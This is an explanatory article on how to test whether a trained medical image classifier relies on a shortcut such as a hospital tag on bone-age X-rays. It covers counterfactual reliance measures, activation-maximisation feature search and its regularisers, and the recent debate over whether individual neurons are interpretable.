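# Testing whether a trained image classifier relies on a given property: feature search and the evidence it provides

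## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a property of an image?

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of categories, called classes. In medicine, the images may be X-rays and the classes diagnoses. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Training favours whatever separates the classes in those examples, which can include things of no medical interest, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray or a ruler beside a mole. Developers, hospitals and regulators therefore have reason to ask whether a trained classifier relies on a property it should ignore. One way to investigate is feature search, which looks for input images that strongly activate chosen parts of the network, to learn what those parts respond to. How much such a search can establish depends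 on what "relies on" means, and reliance is easily confused with two weaker claims.

### From pixels to an answer

A greyscale X-ray enters the program as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. The grid passes through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the ones before. In a convolutional network, a design made for images, many layers consist of filters, which are small grids of adjustable numbers. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how a filter slides across the image and how, at each position, the program multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is an activation. Later layers apply their own filters to the activations of earlier ones, so responses to edges can combine into responses to shapes and whole objects. A unit is one neuron or one convolutional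 channel, which is the full map of activations that a single filter produces.

The last step is simpler. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, divide the network into a backbone, which produces a final list of activations, and a prediction layer, which weights those activations and adds them up. Write h for the list. The score for class c, its logit, is then

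z_c = w_c · h + b_c

where w_c holds one weight for each activation and b_c is a constant. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Only the differences between logits count in it, so raising every logit by the same amount changes nothing.

Training adjusts the filters and weights in many small steps that reduce the error on the labelled examples. The developer then freezes the weights, which makes the classifier a fixed function f that always gives the same output for the same image. Whether the classifier relies on a property depends only on f, whatever its developers intended.

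### The tag example

Doctors compare a child's bone age, estimated from a hand X-ray, with the child's real age to check for hormonal or metabolic disorders. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers to sort hand X-rays into five bone-age groups: infancy or toddler, pre-puberty, early or mid puberty, late puberty and post-puberty. For some classifiers, they first pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto the pre-puberty training images. The tag is unrelated to bone age, but in that training set it identifies an image as pre-puberty.

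Real X-rays carry such things too. *Fully Automated Deep Learning System for Bone Age Assessment* (Lee, Tajmir and colleagues, 2017) lists annotation markers among the five kinds of object in a hand X-ray and describes a preprocessing step that masks out everything except the hand and wrist. From here on, the example is a bone-age classifier that was trained without such masking and may be using a hospital tag.

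A property here is any describable aspect of an image, such as a tag, a blur or the type of scanner. A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. Adebayo and colleagues leave experts in the field to judge whether a property has medical bearing, which is easy for a tag but much harder for age in a chest X-ray. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that age can affect both the image and the risk of disease, so it may be reasonable for a classifier to use it.

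### Present, encoded, relied on

We distinguish three claims about the tag. The first is that the tag is present in the training data and is correlated with the label. The second is that the activations encode the tag, meaning that an analyst could tell from them which images have it. The third is that the output relies on the tag, meaning that the output changes when someone adds, removes or alters the tag without changing anything else in the image.

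A property can be present in the dataset without being encoded in the network. Suppose a masking step removes every tag before the image reaches the network. Tag and label are still correlated in the hospital's files, but no activation can depend on the tag. Analysts usually test for encoding with a probe. They freeze the backbone, replace the prediction layer with a new one, and train the new layer to predict whether the original image had a tag. But in the training set the tag always appears with pre-pubertal bones, so a probe could score well from the bones alone, even with every tag masked. To rule this out, the analyst needs images in which tag and age group vary independently, or has to compare images within one age group.

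*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software toolkit for auditing medical imaging models. Its criterion for what it calls shortcut detection is I(E; A | Y) > 0, where E is the activations, A is the attribute and Y is the label. This means that the activations carry information about the attribute beyond what the label gives. The criterion only concerns whether the activations encode the attribute, so a classifier can meet it even if its output doesn't depend on the attribute.

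A classifier's answer may not depend on a tag in the image even when the units that feed into the answer respond to the tag. For example, a prediction layer might receive only two activations, h₁ and h₂, with every logit depending only on their sum. The bones in the image affect h₁ and h₂ equally. The tag raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, so the sum and the answer stay the same. The difference h₁ − h₂ rises by 2, so a probe that uses the difference will always detect the tag. Glocker and colleagues describe the general case, in which two tasks use the same features with different weights. They conclude that such a model is potentially safe even if its features would predict a patient characteristic that it should not use.

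Measurements on real chest X-rays are consistent with this. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, took the activations of large pretrained networks and removed whatever a linear formula could predict from a given patient attribute. They then retrained a simple classifier on the remainder and recorded how far its AUROC fell (a measure of how well scores separate two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A probe could recover the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the AUROC for detecting findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it lowered detection by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 attributes. These drops don't quite measure reliance in the sense above, because the researchers did not edit any images, they tested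 a retrained classifier, and they describe the result as an association rather than a causal effect.

Brown and colleagues compared classifiers that detected fluid around the lungs and encoded patient age about equally well. A probe could estimate age from their activations to within about nine years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in classifiers trained on data where age and disease were nearly unlinked, and by 47% in those trained on data where the link had been strengthened. Measuring only how well the classifiers encoded age would not have revealed this difference.

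If a classifier encodes a property, that is still some reason to suspect that it relies on it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease classifiers for several kinds of medical image strongly encode age, race and sex, and links this encoding to unequal performance between patient groups. Also, the prediction layer receives only the activations, so a tag can affect the output only if it changes them.

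### Comparing two versions of one image

The definition of reliance is an experiment: run f on an image with the tag, run it on the same image without the tag, and compare. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests of medical visual reasoning, takes the same line under the heading "Cue Presence Is Not Cue Dependence", and ties cue use to what happens to correctness after someone removes or neutralises the cue. For a classifier the quantity of interest is an average over a population P of images:

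R = average over x in P of [ s_c(x with tag) − s_c(x without tag) ]

Here s_c measures the output for class c. It can be the logit, the probability, or a value that is 1 if the classifier picks that class and 0 otherwise. Because R is an average, it can be zero even when the classifier uses the tag, for example if the tag raises the score on half the images and lowers it equally on the rest. The spread of the differences therefore matters as well.

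Adebayo and colleagues use a version of this that they call the spurious score. They take images that have no tag and that the classifier does not assign to pre-puberty, add the tag, and measure the share that the classifier then assigns to pre-puberty. Whether the classifier counts as relying on the tag can change with the choice of images, the choice of class, and the cut-offs for the score.

How often the tag changes the classifier's answer depends on the population of images. Suppose the tag adds 2 to the pre-puberty logit of every image, and only one other class is in contention. At a clinic that sees mostly borderline children, the pre-puberty logit might trail by 1 before the tag is added. The tag then raises the probability of pre-puberty from 0.27 to 0.73, which changes the answer. At a clinic for older teenagers, the logit might trail by 5, so the tag raises the probability only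 from 0.007 to 0.047 and no answer changes. The network and the tag's effect on the logit are the same at both clinics. Adding and removing the tag can also have different effects. Removing it from an X-ray of an obviously young hand may not change the answer, because the bones are already enough to classify the image as pre-puberty.

The class has to be named because the tag was associated with only one of the five. A tester who checked only whether tagged images moved into late puberty could find no effect, even though the classifier assigns most of them to pre-puberty.

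A definition of reliance also needs a threshold for how large a change counts. Adebayo and colleagues treat a classifier as reliant if its score is above 0.85 and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. These cutoffs suit an experiment that needs two clearly different groups of models, but they would be an odd safety standard, since a "normal" classifier could still move nearly one eligible child in ten into the wrong group because of a tag. A clinical threshold makes more sense. In their stress test of a bone-age program, *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2024) counted development as delayed or advanced when bone age was more than two standard deviations from the child's real age. By that standard, a shift of a few months matters if it moves a child across the threshold.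 They could apply it to only one of their two image collections, because the other did not include the children's real ages.

A change in the classifier's output can also matter when the predicted class stays the same. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a classifier for collapsed lungs that is over-confident when a chest drain is visible and under-confident when none is visible, which would mislead a doctor who relies on the predicted probability.

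Reliance in this sense includes more than the use of shortcuts. The program that Santomartino and colleagues tested was not robust to rotations, flips and changes of brightness, even though these may not have predicted bone age in its training data.

### Four ways to deny it

"The classifier does not use the tag" can mean four different things, and they call for different evidence.

It can mean that the tag is *not encoded*, so no method could recover it from the activations. This is the strongest denial and the hardest to support, because when one probe fails, another method might still succeed. After Kim and colleagues removed the linear trace of sex from their activations, a small neural network still predicted sex from them with an AUROC of 0.97.

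It can mean that the tag is *encoded but not used*, as in the network with two activations, where the effects cancel exactly. In a real network, exact cancellation on every possible image is very unlikely. People who say this probably mean that the tag is *used too little to matter*. That is a separate claim, that the change in output stays below a stated limit for a named class and a named population.

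Or it can mean that the classifier *did not use the tag on the images tested*. That describes one experiment and does not cover a tag in another typeface or another corner. Testing every possible image is impossible, as Kästner and Crook note of such systems in general. With 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images of 299 by 299 pixels has more than 215,000 digits.

A regulator usually needs to know that a property is "used too little to matter" for the patients the device is meant to serve. Requiring "not encoded" would reject classifiers that do no harm. "Not used on the images tested" is too weak by itself, but it supports the claim the regulator needs if the tested images are a fair sample of the intended patients. "Not encoded" is worth requiring in one case, when other developers may reuse the classifier's backbone. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* observes that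 developers increasingly train a new prediction layer on someone else's frozen backbone, and the new layer could use a tag that the original layer ignored.

### Why good test accuracy does not help

Developers normally set aside some labelled images before training and measure accuracy on them afterwards. Lee and colleagues, for example, drew 15% of their images at random for testing. A random draw reproduces the patterns in the collection. If every pre-puberty image in the collection has a tag, every pre-puberty image in the test set has one too, and a classifier that responds only to the tag will get that whole group right. The score is therefore equally compatible with all four denials and with heavy reliance.

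It can even favour the wrong classifier. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* reports an experiment on dog photographs with geometric shapes added to the background that indicated the class. A standard classifier reached an F1 score of 0.926 (1 is perfect) on test images with the same shapes, but 0.419 on images without them. A network built to resist background cues scored 0.548 with the shapes and 0.553 without them. A developer who had only test images with the shapes would have chosen the standard classifier.

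An obvious remedy is to test on images from somewhere else, but this is less common than one might expect. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in 173. The new images also have to break the link between tag and age group. If a second hospital put a similar-looking tag on the X-rays of its younger patients, accuracy would stay as high as before.

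## How does activation maximisation search for what a unit responds to?

Activation maximisation needs no X-rays, so a developer can use it even without X-rays that separate tag from age group. An analyst picks a unit or a logit of the trained network, and an optimisation program builds an image that makes it as active as possible. The analyst then treats this image, called a feature visualisation, as a picture of what the unit or logit responds to.

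Searching the training images for those that activate the unit most would be simpler than synthesising an image. However, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that this often leaves the cause of the activation unclear. A unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch could be responding to the bird or to the branch. The tag example has the same problem, since every training image with a tag also shows pre-pubertal bones. A synthesised image can contain the tag without the bones, or the bones without the tag.

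### The objective

The search tries to solve

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − R(x) ]

Here a(x) is the activation that image x produces, and R(x) is the regulariser, which is large for unwanted kinds of image. The solution x* is the image that maximises a(x) − R(x). Many versions multiply R by a constant λ, which sets the weight of the penalty.

The analyst first chooses which activation a(x) to maximise. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the method, lists single neurons, channels, whole layers and class scores as options. A neuron at one position responds only to one patch of the image. For a channel, a(x) adds up the activations at all positions, so the pattern can appear anywhere in the image and often appears several times. The analyst can also minimise the activation. The chapter shows a unit for which maximising produces wheels and minimising produces something with eyes. A search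 that only maximises would miss a tag that lowers a unit's activation, as the tag did for h₂ in the network with two activations.

For a class, a can be the logit or the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses the logit, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the logits of the other classes. That reason is weaker when the aim is to find shortcuts. A picture of an ordinary hand might raise all five age-group logits together without changing the predicted group. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues' survey notes that an image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the logit for "impala", a similar antelope. In *VITAL* (2025), Görgün, Schiele and Fischer gave a classifier images made by maximising its own logits. The classifier assigned only 29% of the images from one leading method to the intended class. The logarithm of the probability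 seems a better target for finding what separates pre-puberty from the other groups, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it works well in practice.

### The search, step by step

The program starts with an image of random pixel values, runs the network on it and records the activation. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. Training uses the same calculation to change the weights. Here the weights stay frozen and the program changes the pixels:

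x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of the steps. Some regularisers have no convenient gradient, so the program instead applies an operation such as a slight blur to the image at each step. It stops when the activation no longer rises or after a set number of steps. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 steps. The analyst can then restart from different noise to see whether the search produces the same picture.

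For example, suppose two numbers describe an image, x₁ for the amount of broad shape and x₂ for the amount of fine detail. Let a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and R(x) = 0.5(x₁² + x₂²). The gradient of a − R is (3 − x₁, 4 − x₂). Starting from (0, 0) with a step of 0.5, the search moves to (1.5, 2), then to (2.25, 3), and each further step halves the remaining distance to (3, 4), where the gradient is zero and the activation is 25. Without R, the gradient would be (3, 4) everywhere, and both numbers would grow without limit.

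This function has a single peak, so the search reaches it from any start, but the activation of a unit deep in a network can have many peaks. The gradient only shows how the activation changes close to the current image, so the search climbs the nearest slope and stops at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the objective. A higher maximum may exist elsewhere. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to the tag and more weakly to the edge of a finger bone. If the initial noise looks slightly more like bone than like lettering, the search may produce an image of bone, and there may be no series of small improvements that leads from there to a tag.

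Restarting only partly checks this. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and tried nine random starts for each unit. Their networks were small, trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starts gave roughly the same pattern. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or the units tended to have one main peak.

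Later work suggests that random starts may agree only because one peak is easy to reach from noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, started from averages of similar photographs instead and got clearly different pictures for the same unit, such as a single red pepper and a group of green ones. But when they started from a photograph of a stuffed pepper, the search produced a whole pepper. They could not tell whether the network had never linked stuffing with the class or whether whole peppers, being more common, had a peak that could be reached from more starting points.

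### Why a search without a regulariser produces noise

Without R, the search usually produces an image full of high-frequency patterns, where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Nguyen and colleagues' survey shows one such image, which looks like coloured static but which a classifier labels "bell pepper".

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401. Suppose that changing any one pixel by one shade of grey changes the activation by only 0.001. If these effects add up, changing every pixel by one shade in the favourable direction raises the activation by about 89, and nobody looking at the image would notice the change. Drawing a recognisable object requires coordinated changes to thousands of pixels, and the gradient does not favour coordination in itself.

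The network's design adds to the problem. Olah and colleagues point to filters that move several pixels at a time and to pooling, which shrinks a layer by merging neighbouring values. Both give some pixels larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern that the search copies into the image. They say nobody fully understands the effect.

These images resemble adversarial examples, which are real images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The generated images accurately show what activates the unit. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, note that networks can classify well using high-frequency information that people cannot recognise. A regulariser that removes high-frequency patterns therefore makes the picture easier to read but may also remove something the classifier uses.

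### Penalties on size and on fine detail

Researchers developed most of the standard regularisers between 2009 and 2017. The earliest limited the overall size of the pixel values. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the pixel values after every step so that their overall size matched the average for the training examples. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* subtracted λ times the sum of the squared pixel values from the objective. Such penalties favour low contrast and discourage extreme pixels, but shuffling an image's pixels leaves the sum unchanged, so noise is penalised no more than a smooth picture with the same pixel values.

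Total variation, introduced to the field by Mahendran and Vedaldi in 2015, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it favours flat areas with few edges between them. Blurring the image slightly at each step, another technique from 2015, has a related effect. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) treats blurring as equivalent to a penalty on squared differences. If brightness jumps by 1 between two pixels, both penalties are 1. If it rises by the same amount in ten steps of 0.1, total variation is still 1, but the squared differences add up to only 0.1. Blurring therefore favours gradual transitions over sharp edges, while total variation penalises both equally for the same overall change in brightness. Both methods penalise small lettering heavily because it packs many edges into a small area.

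In the two-number example, making the penalty on fine detail 16 times as heavy gives R(x) = 0.5x₁² + 8x₂². The gradient for x₂ becomes 4 − 16x₂, and the optimum moves from (3, 4) to (3, 0.25). (The search also needs smaller steps. With the old step of 0.5, x₂ would go from 0 to 2 to −12 and never settle.) The unit is still more sensitive to fine detail than to broad shape, but the picture now contains twelve times as much shape as detail. Anyone looking at it would conclude that the unit responds to shapes. The regulariser therefore determines which features a search can find, as well as how readable they are.

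Baust and colleagues searched for images that activate the "king crab" class of a photograph classifier, and compared blurring the image at each step with blurring only the gradient. Blurring the image smooths everything drawn in earlier steps again, while blurring only the gradient smooths each change once. Blurring only the gradient gave pictures with nothing but fine detail. Blurring the image also gave coarse structure, including people in the background holding the crab, as they do in some of the training photographs. The result covers one class and was judged by eye, but the people are the kind of shortcut an auditor would want to find, and whether they appeared depended on a smoothing option.

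### Transformations and Fourier parameterisation

Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. High-frequency noise often activates the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters, so it loses its effect when the image moves. The search therefore favours patterns that still activate the unit after small changes like these. It is less likely to find anything that matters only at one exact position, which could include a mark that a scanner always prints in the same place.

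Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole picture to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. In Fourier parameterisation, the program adjusts these waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues did this after scaling the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy in ordinary images, which makes fine detail grow more slowly. They call this preconditioning and doubt that it is really a regulariser, because it changes the path of the search but not where the activation peaks.

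In the two-number example, this means keeping the original penalty and making the steps for x₂ 16 times smaller. After two steps the search is at about (2.25, 0.25), similar to the result of the heavy penalty. If it continues, it still reaches (3, 4), but x₂ needs 73 steps to get nine-tenths of the way, while x₁ needs four. Real searches often stop before that point. Olah and colleagues found that their images kept improving as they greatly increased the number of steps. Stopping early can therefore hide fine detail, just as a penalty can.

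MACO, a 2023 method from Fel and colleagues, imposes a firmer limit. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, it fixes the strength of each wave at a value taken from natural images and lets the search change only the phases, which determine where the crests fall. The image therefore cannot contain more fine detail than those strengths allow, however long the search runs.

### Image generators

The most realistic pictures come from letting a second network do the drawing. In 2016 Nguyen and other researchers trained a generator G, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image resembling a photograph. The search then adjusts the list h in place of the pixels:

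h* = argmax over h of [ a(G(h)) − R(h) ]

The search can only produce images that G can draw. This removes the static and gives whole objects instead of scattered fragments, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a feature in the picture may come from the generator, the network under study, or both. In the tag example, a generator trained on images without tags may be unable to draw one, even for a unit that responds to tags. A generator trained on the hospital's own X-rays may have learned to draw tags and young bones together, so the picture for a unit that responds only to the bones would include a tag.

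Some evidence indicates that generators are more flexible than this suggests. The same researchers trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the generator, which had learned from normal photographs, produced pictures in the swapped colours. In another test, they searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches without birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network still reported a bird, which confirmed the shortcut that the search had exposed.

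### Looking for several images that activate one unit

An ordinary search returns one image per run, and a unit may respond to several different things. Diversity objectives deal with this by optimising a group of images together and rewarding differences between them:

maximise Σᵢ [ a(xᵢ) − R(xᵢ) ] − μ Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

μ sets the weight of the reward, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In Olah and colleagues' version, vᵢ records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions, summed over image i. Moving an object across the picture hardly changes this list, so the images have to differ in content or texture, not just layout.

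For one unit studied by Olah and colleagues, a simple search produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. A search for a diverse set of images also produced some without eyes and one with upward curves. All of them showed fur, and real photographs broadly confirmed that the unit responds to fur texture. Another unit turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars. If a unit responds to both bones and tags, a diverse search is more likely to show the tag, because once one image shows bone, the others score higher by showing something else. Rewarding differences between images can also introduce objects unrelated to the unit, such as the stray eyes that Olah and colleagues mention. An unexpected object in a diverse set is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak evidence on its own.

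The alternative is to vary the starting point. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters by their activations. For each cluster, they started a search from the average of the 15 images nearest its centre. For "grocery store", this produced images of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and the shop front seen from the car park. The method needs the training images, which an outside auditor may not have. The researchers also set the number of clusters by hand and describe finding the true number as an open problem, so an analyst cannot tell from the pictures whether they cover everything the unit responds to.

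### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on keeping the images realistic. Görgün and colleagues' *VITAL* adjusts an image until the activations in selected layers have the same distribution of values as in a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a class, the references are random images of that class. If all of them have a tag, matching their activations would tend to reproduce the tag whether or not the class's logit depends on it. Görgün and colleagues recognise the general problem, giving the example of grass behind animals, and reduce it by weighting each activation by its estimated contribution to the chosen unit, which makes the result depend on that estimate.

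*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematically what regularisers do. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) acts as a prior, an assumption about which images are plausible regardless of the unit. The resulting image therefore reflects both what the unit responds to and what the regulariser penalises least.

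They also object to taking the single most probable image, because it can be very untypical. If pixels were independent random values centred on grey, the most probable image would be plain grey, though almost no random draw would look like that. Their alternative draws samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β a(x))

where p is the distribution of natural images, as learned by a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps), and β sets how strongly the activation counts. At each step the program nudges the image towards higher activation. Four people rated the results for 100 features of a large vision network on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO at a similar level of activation. The ratings measure how clearly the images convey a shared meaning, which is different from whether that meaning is correct. Zhou and colleagues themselves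 warn that a preference for natural images can miss unnatural evidence that matters to the model.

Others have changed how the generator is controlled. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model draw an image that activates the chosen units. Zhou and colleagues object that many features are hard to put into words, so no prompt will produce them. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) train a generator whose internal code is organised by the activations of the units under study, so each picture does not need a separate search.

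The older recipe is still in use, often with new targets. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses Olah and colleagues' random transformations to search for an image whose activations point along a concept vector, a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a named property. *SALVE* (2025) combines a size penalty, total variation and random transformations to search for images that activate the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of a few items from a learned list. Targets like these let an analyst search for patterns that the network spreads over many units.

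## Which parts of the network have to be searched for a named property?

An analyst searching for the tag by activation maximisation can maximise one of the five age-group logits, a unit inside the network, a combination of units, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. Anything that raises one logit above the others affects the answer, but each logit combines so many influences that the image maximising it may not show the tag. A unit inside the network combines fewer influences, so the tag should be easier to see in its image, but the later layers may not use that unit.

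### Class logits

Maximising the pre-puberty logit is not enough, because the tag could favour pre-puberty by lowering the other four logits. The analyst therefore has to minimise each logit as well, or search for images that increase the difference between two logits. Each difference depends on a single direction in the last layer's activations:

z_c − z_d = (w_c − w_d) · h + (b_c − b_d)

With five classes, only four of these directions are independent. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the prediction layer receives 2,048 activations, so its answer depends on four dimensions out of 2,048. If a tag changes the activations only in the other 2,044, a probe can detect it but the answer stays the same. A logit search doesn't have this weakness. A complete one, which would find every pattern that changes a logit difference, would cover everything the answer depends on.

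Real searches return a few images near the peaks. The tag will appear in them only if it raises the activation by more than it raises the penalty. Suppose the best image of young bones without a tag gives a pre-puberty logit of 40, and adding a tag would raise this to 42. If the tag also adds 3 to the penalty, the highest-scoring image has no tag, even though an increase of 2 in the logit can change the classifier's answer for borderline children.

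### Counting the searches for one layer

Searching unit by unit separates the influences that a logit adds together. Every effect of the tag on the answer has to pass through the last layer, so in principle the analyst needs to search only that layer. Earlier layers may respond to lettering more distinctly, but later layers may discard that information.

Maximising and minimising every channel in the last layer of ResNet-50, with nine random starts each, as Erhan and colleagues used, takes 2,048 × 2 × 9 = 36,864 searches. The table compares this layer with other targets, assuming 2,560 steps per search, as in *Feature Visualization*, and a computer that performs 100 steps a second.

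| Target | Number of targets | Searches | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class logits | 5 | 90 | 38 minutes |
| Channels in the last layer | 2,048 | 36,864 | 11 days |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder (maximised only) | 16,384 | 147,456 | 44 days |
| Neurons (one channel at one position) | 100,352 | 1,806,336 | 1.5 years |
| Sums and differences of two channels | 4,192,256 | 75,460,608 | 61 years |

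The autoencoder's size is only an example. The neuron count assumes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which give each channel 49 positions.

Eleven days of computing is feasible, and several computers can share the work. Looking at the pictures is harder, because 36,864 pictures at ten seconds each take 102 hours, and the viewer has to recognise a tag that may appear only as a few strokes.

Finding a tag in a unit's picture shows only that the network encodes the tag, which a probe could also show. The prediction layer may give that unit nearly the same weight for all five classes, or another unit may cancel its effect. The analyst can at least read off the five weights for a unit in the last layer, but an earlier unit's effect on the prediction depends on all the layers after it.

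### Why units and properties don't match one to one

A polysemantic unit responds to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron to support the then-standard view that single neurons are poor units for understanding a network.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units by giving each property its own combination of units. Suppose a layer has two units and three properties are useful. Growth plates change the two activations by (1, 0), wide fingers by (−0.5, 0.87) and the tag by (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit can detect the tag by giving the two activations weights of −0.5 and −0.87. The weighted sum is about 1 for a tag and −0.5 for either of the other properties, and a cut-off at zero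 removes the negative values. This works well if the properties rarely appear together. However, maximising the two units would produce growth plates and wide fingers, and the tag could appear only when the analyst minimises them.

A network can also spread a single property thinly over many units, because training rewards only the final answer. Suppose the tag raises each of the 2,048 activations by 0.01, and each activation has a weight of 0.1 in the pre-puberty logit. This raises the logit by about 2, which is enough to change borderline answers. But the tag affects each unit far less than whatever activates that unit most, so all 36,864 searches could miss it.

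### The dispute over single units

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argued that the field had misread its main examples of superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was one of the researchers who first studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. According to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

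He also retrained InceptionV1 with a better architecture but the same size and training data. He estimates that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that responded to unrelated things.

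Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate for one language model based on neuron poles, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire studied another language model and found that most neurons had one role or one dominant role, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

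In November, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what each neuron in a language model adds to the output, as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron added the name "John" in two unrelated settings, text about a program called John the Ripper, which cracks passwords, and text about the Gospel of John. An automated description of what activates this neuron didn't mention John. Activation maximisation has the same limitation, because it shows what activates a unit but not what the unit contributes to the answer.

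However, the news summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. As recently as August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) described neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects superposition in the channel that carries information between a language model's layers, but not in the neurons.

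An analyst also has more neurons to combine in a larger network, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how few neurons can stay active for each token (a word or piece of a word) in 23 language models before predictions get more than slightly worse. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons required fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

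If Cammarata is right, searching unit by unit becomes more useful. Most units would need only a few restarts, because each would have one main thing to find. If the shares he estimated for a language model also held for the 4,096 poles in the last layer of ResNet-50, about 290 would have two related jobs and about 80 to 160 would remain unexplained, so the analyst could concentrate on these. But those shares are a guess about a different kind of network, and the evidence from image classifiers comes mainly from the redesigned InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that the original design, also called GoogLeNet, still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. Lee and colleagues built their bone-age program on that design.

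Even if its units were readable, a search could miss the hospital tag, because a unit with a clear main role may also respond to the tag weakly or rarely. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare tornado mode, and a shortcut could have a similar secondary role. A unit that responds to V shapes could also respond to the M in "MGH", though its picture would not suggest a hospital tag. A property can also involve many units. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *Part 2* of their work, single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

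### Units that respond to absence

A unit can also carry information about a property by becoming more active when the property is missing. In *What is Missing?* (2026), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, and some other input that keeps its activation high when the concept is absent.

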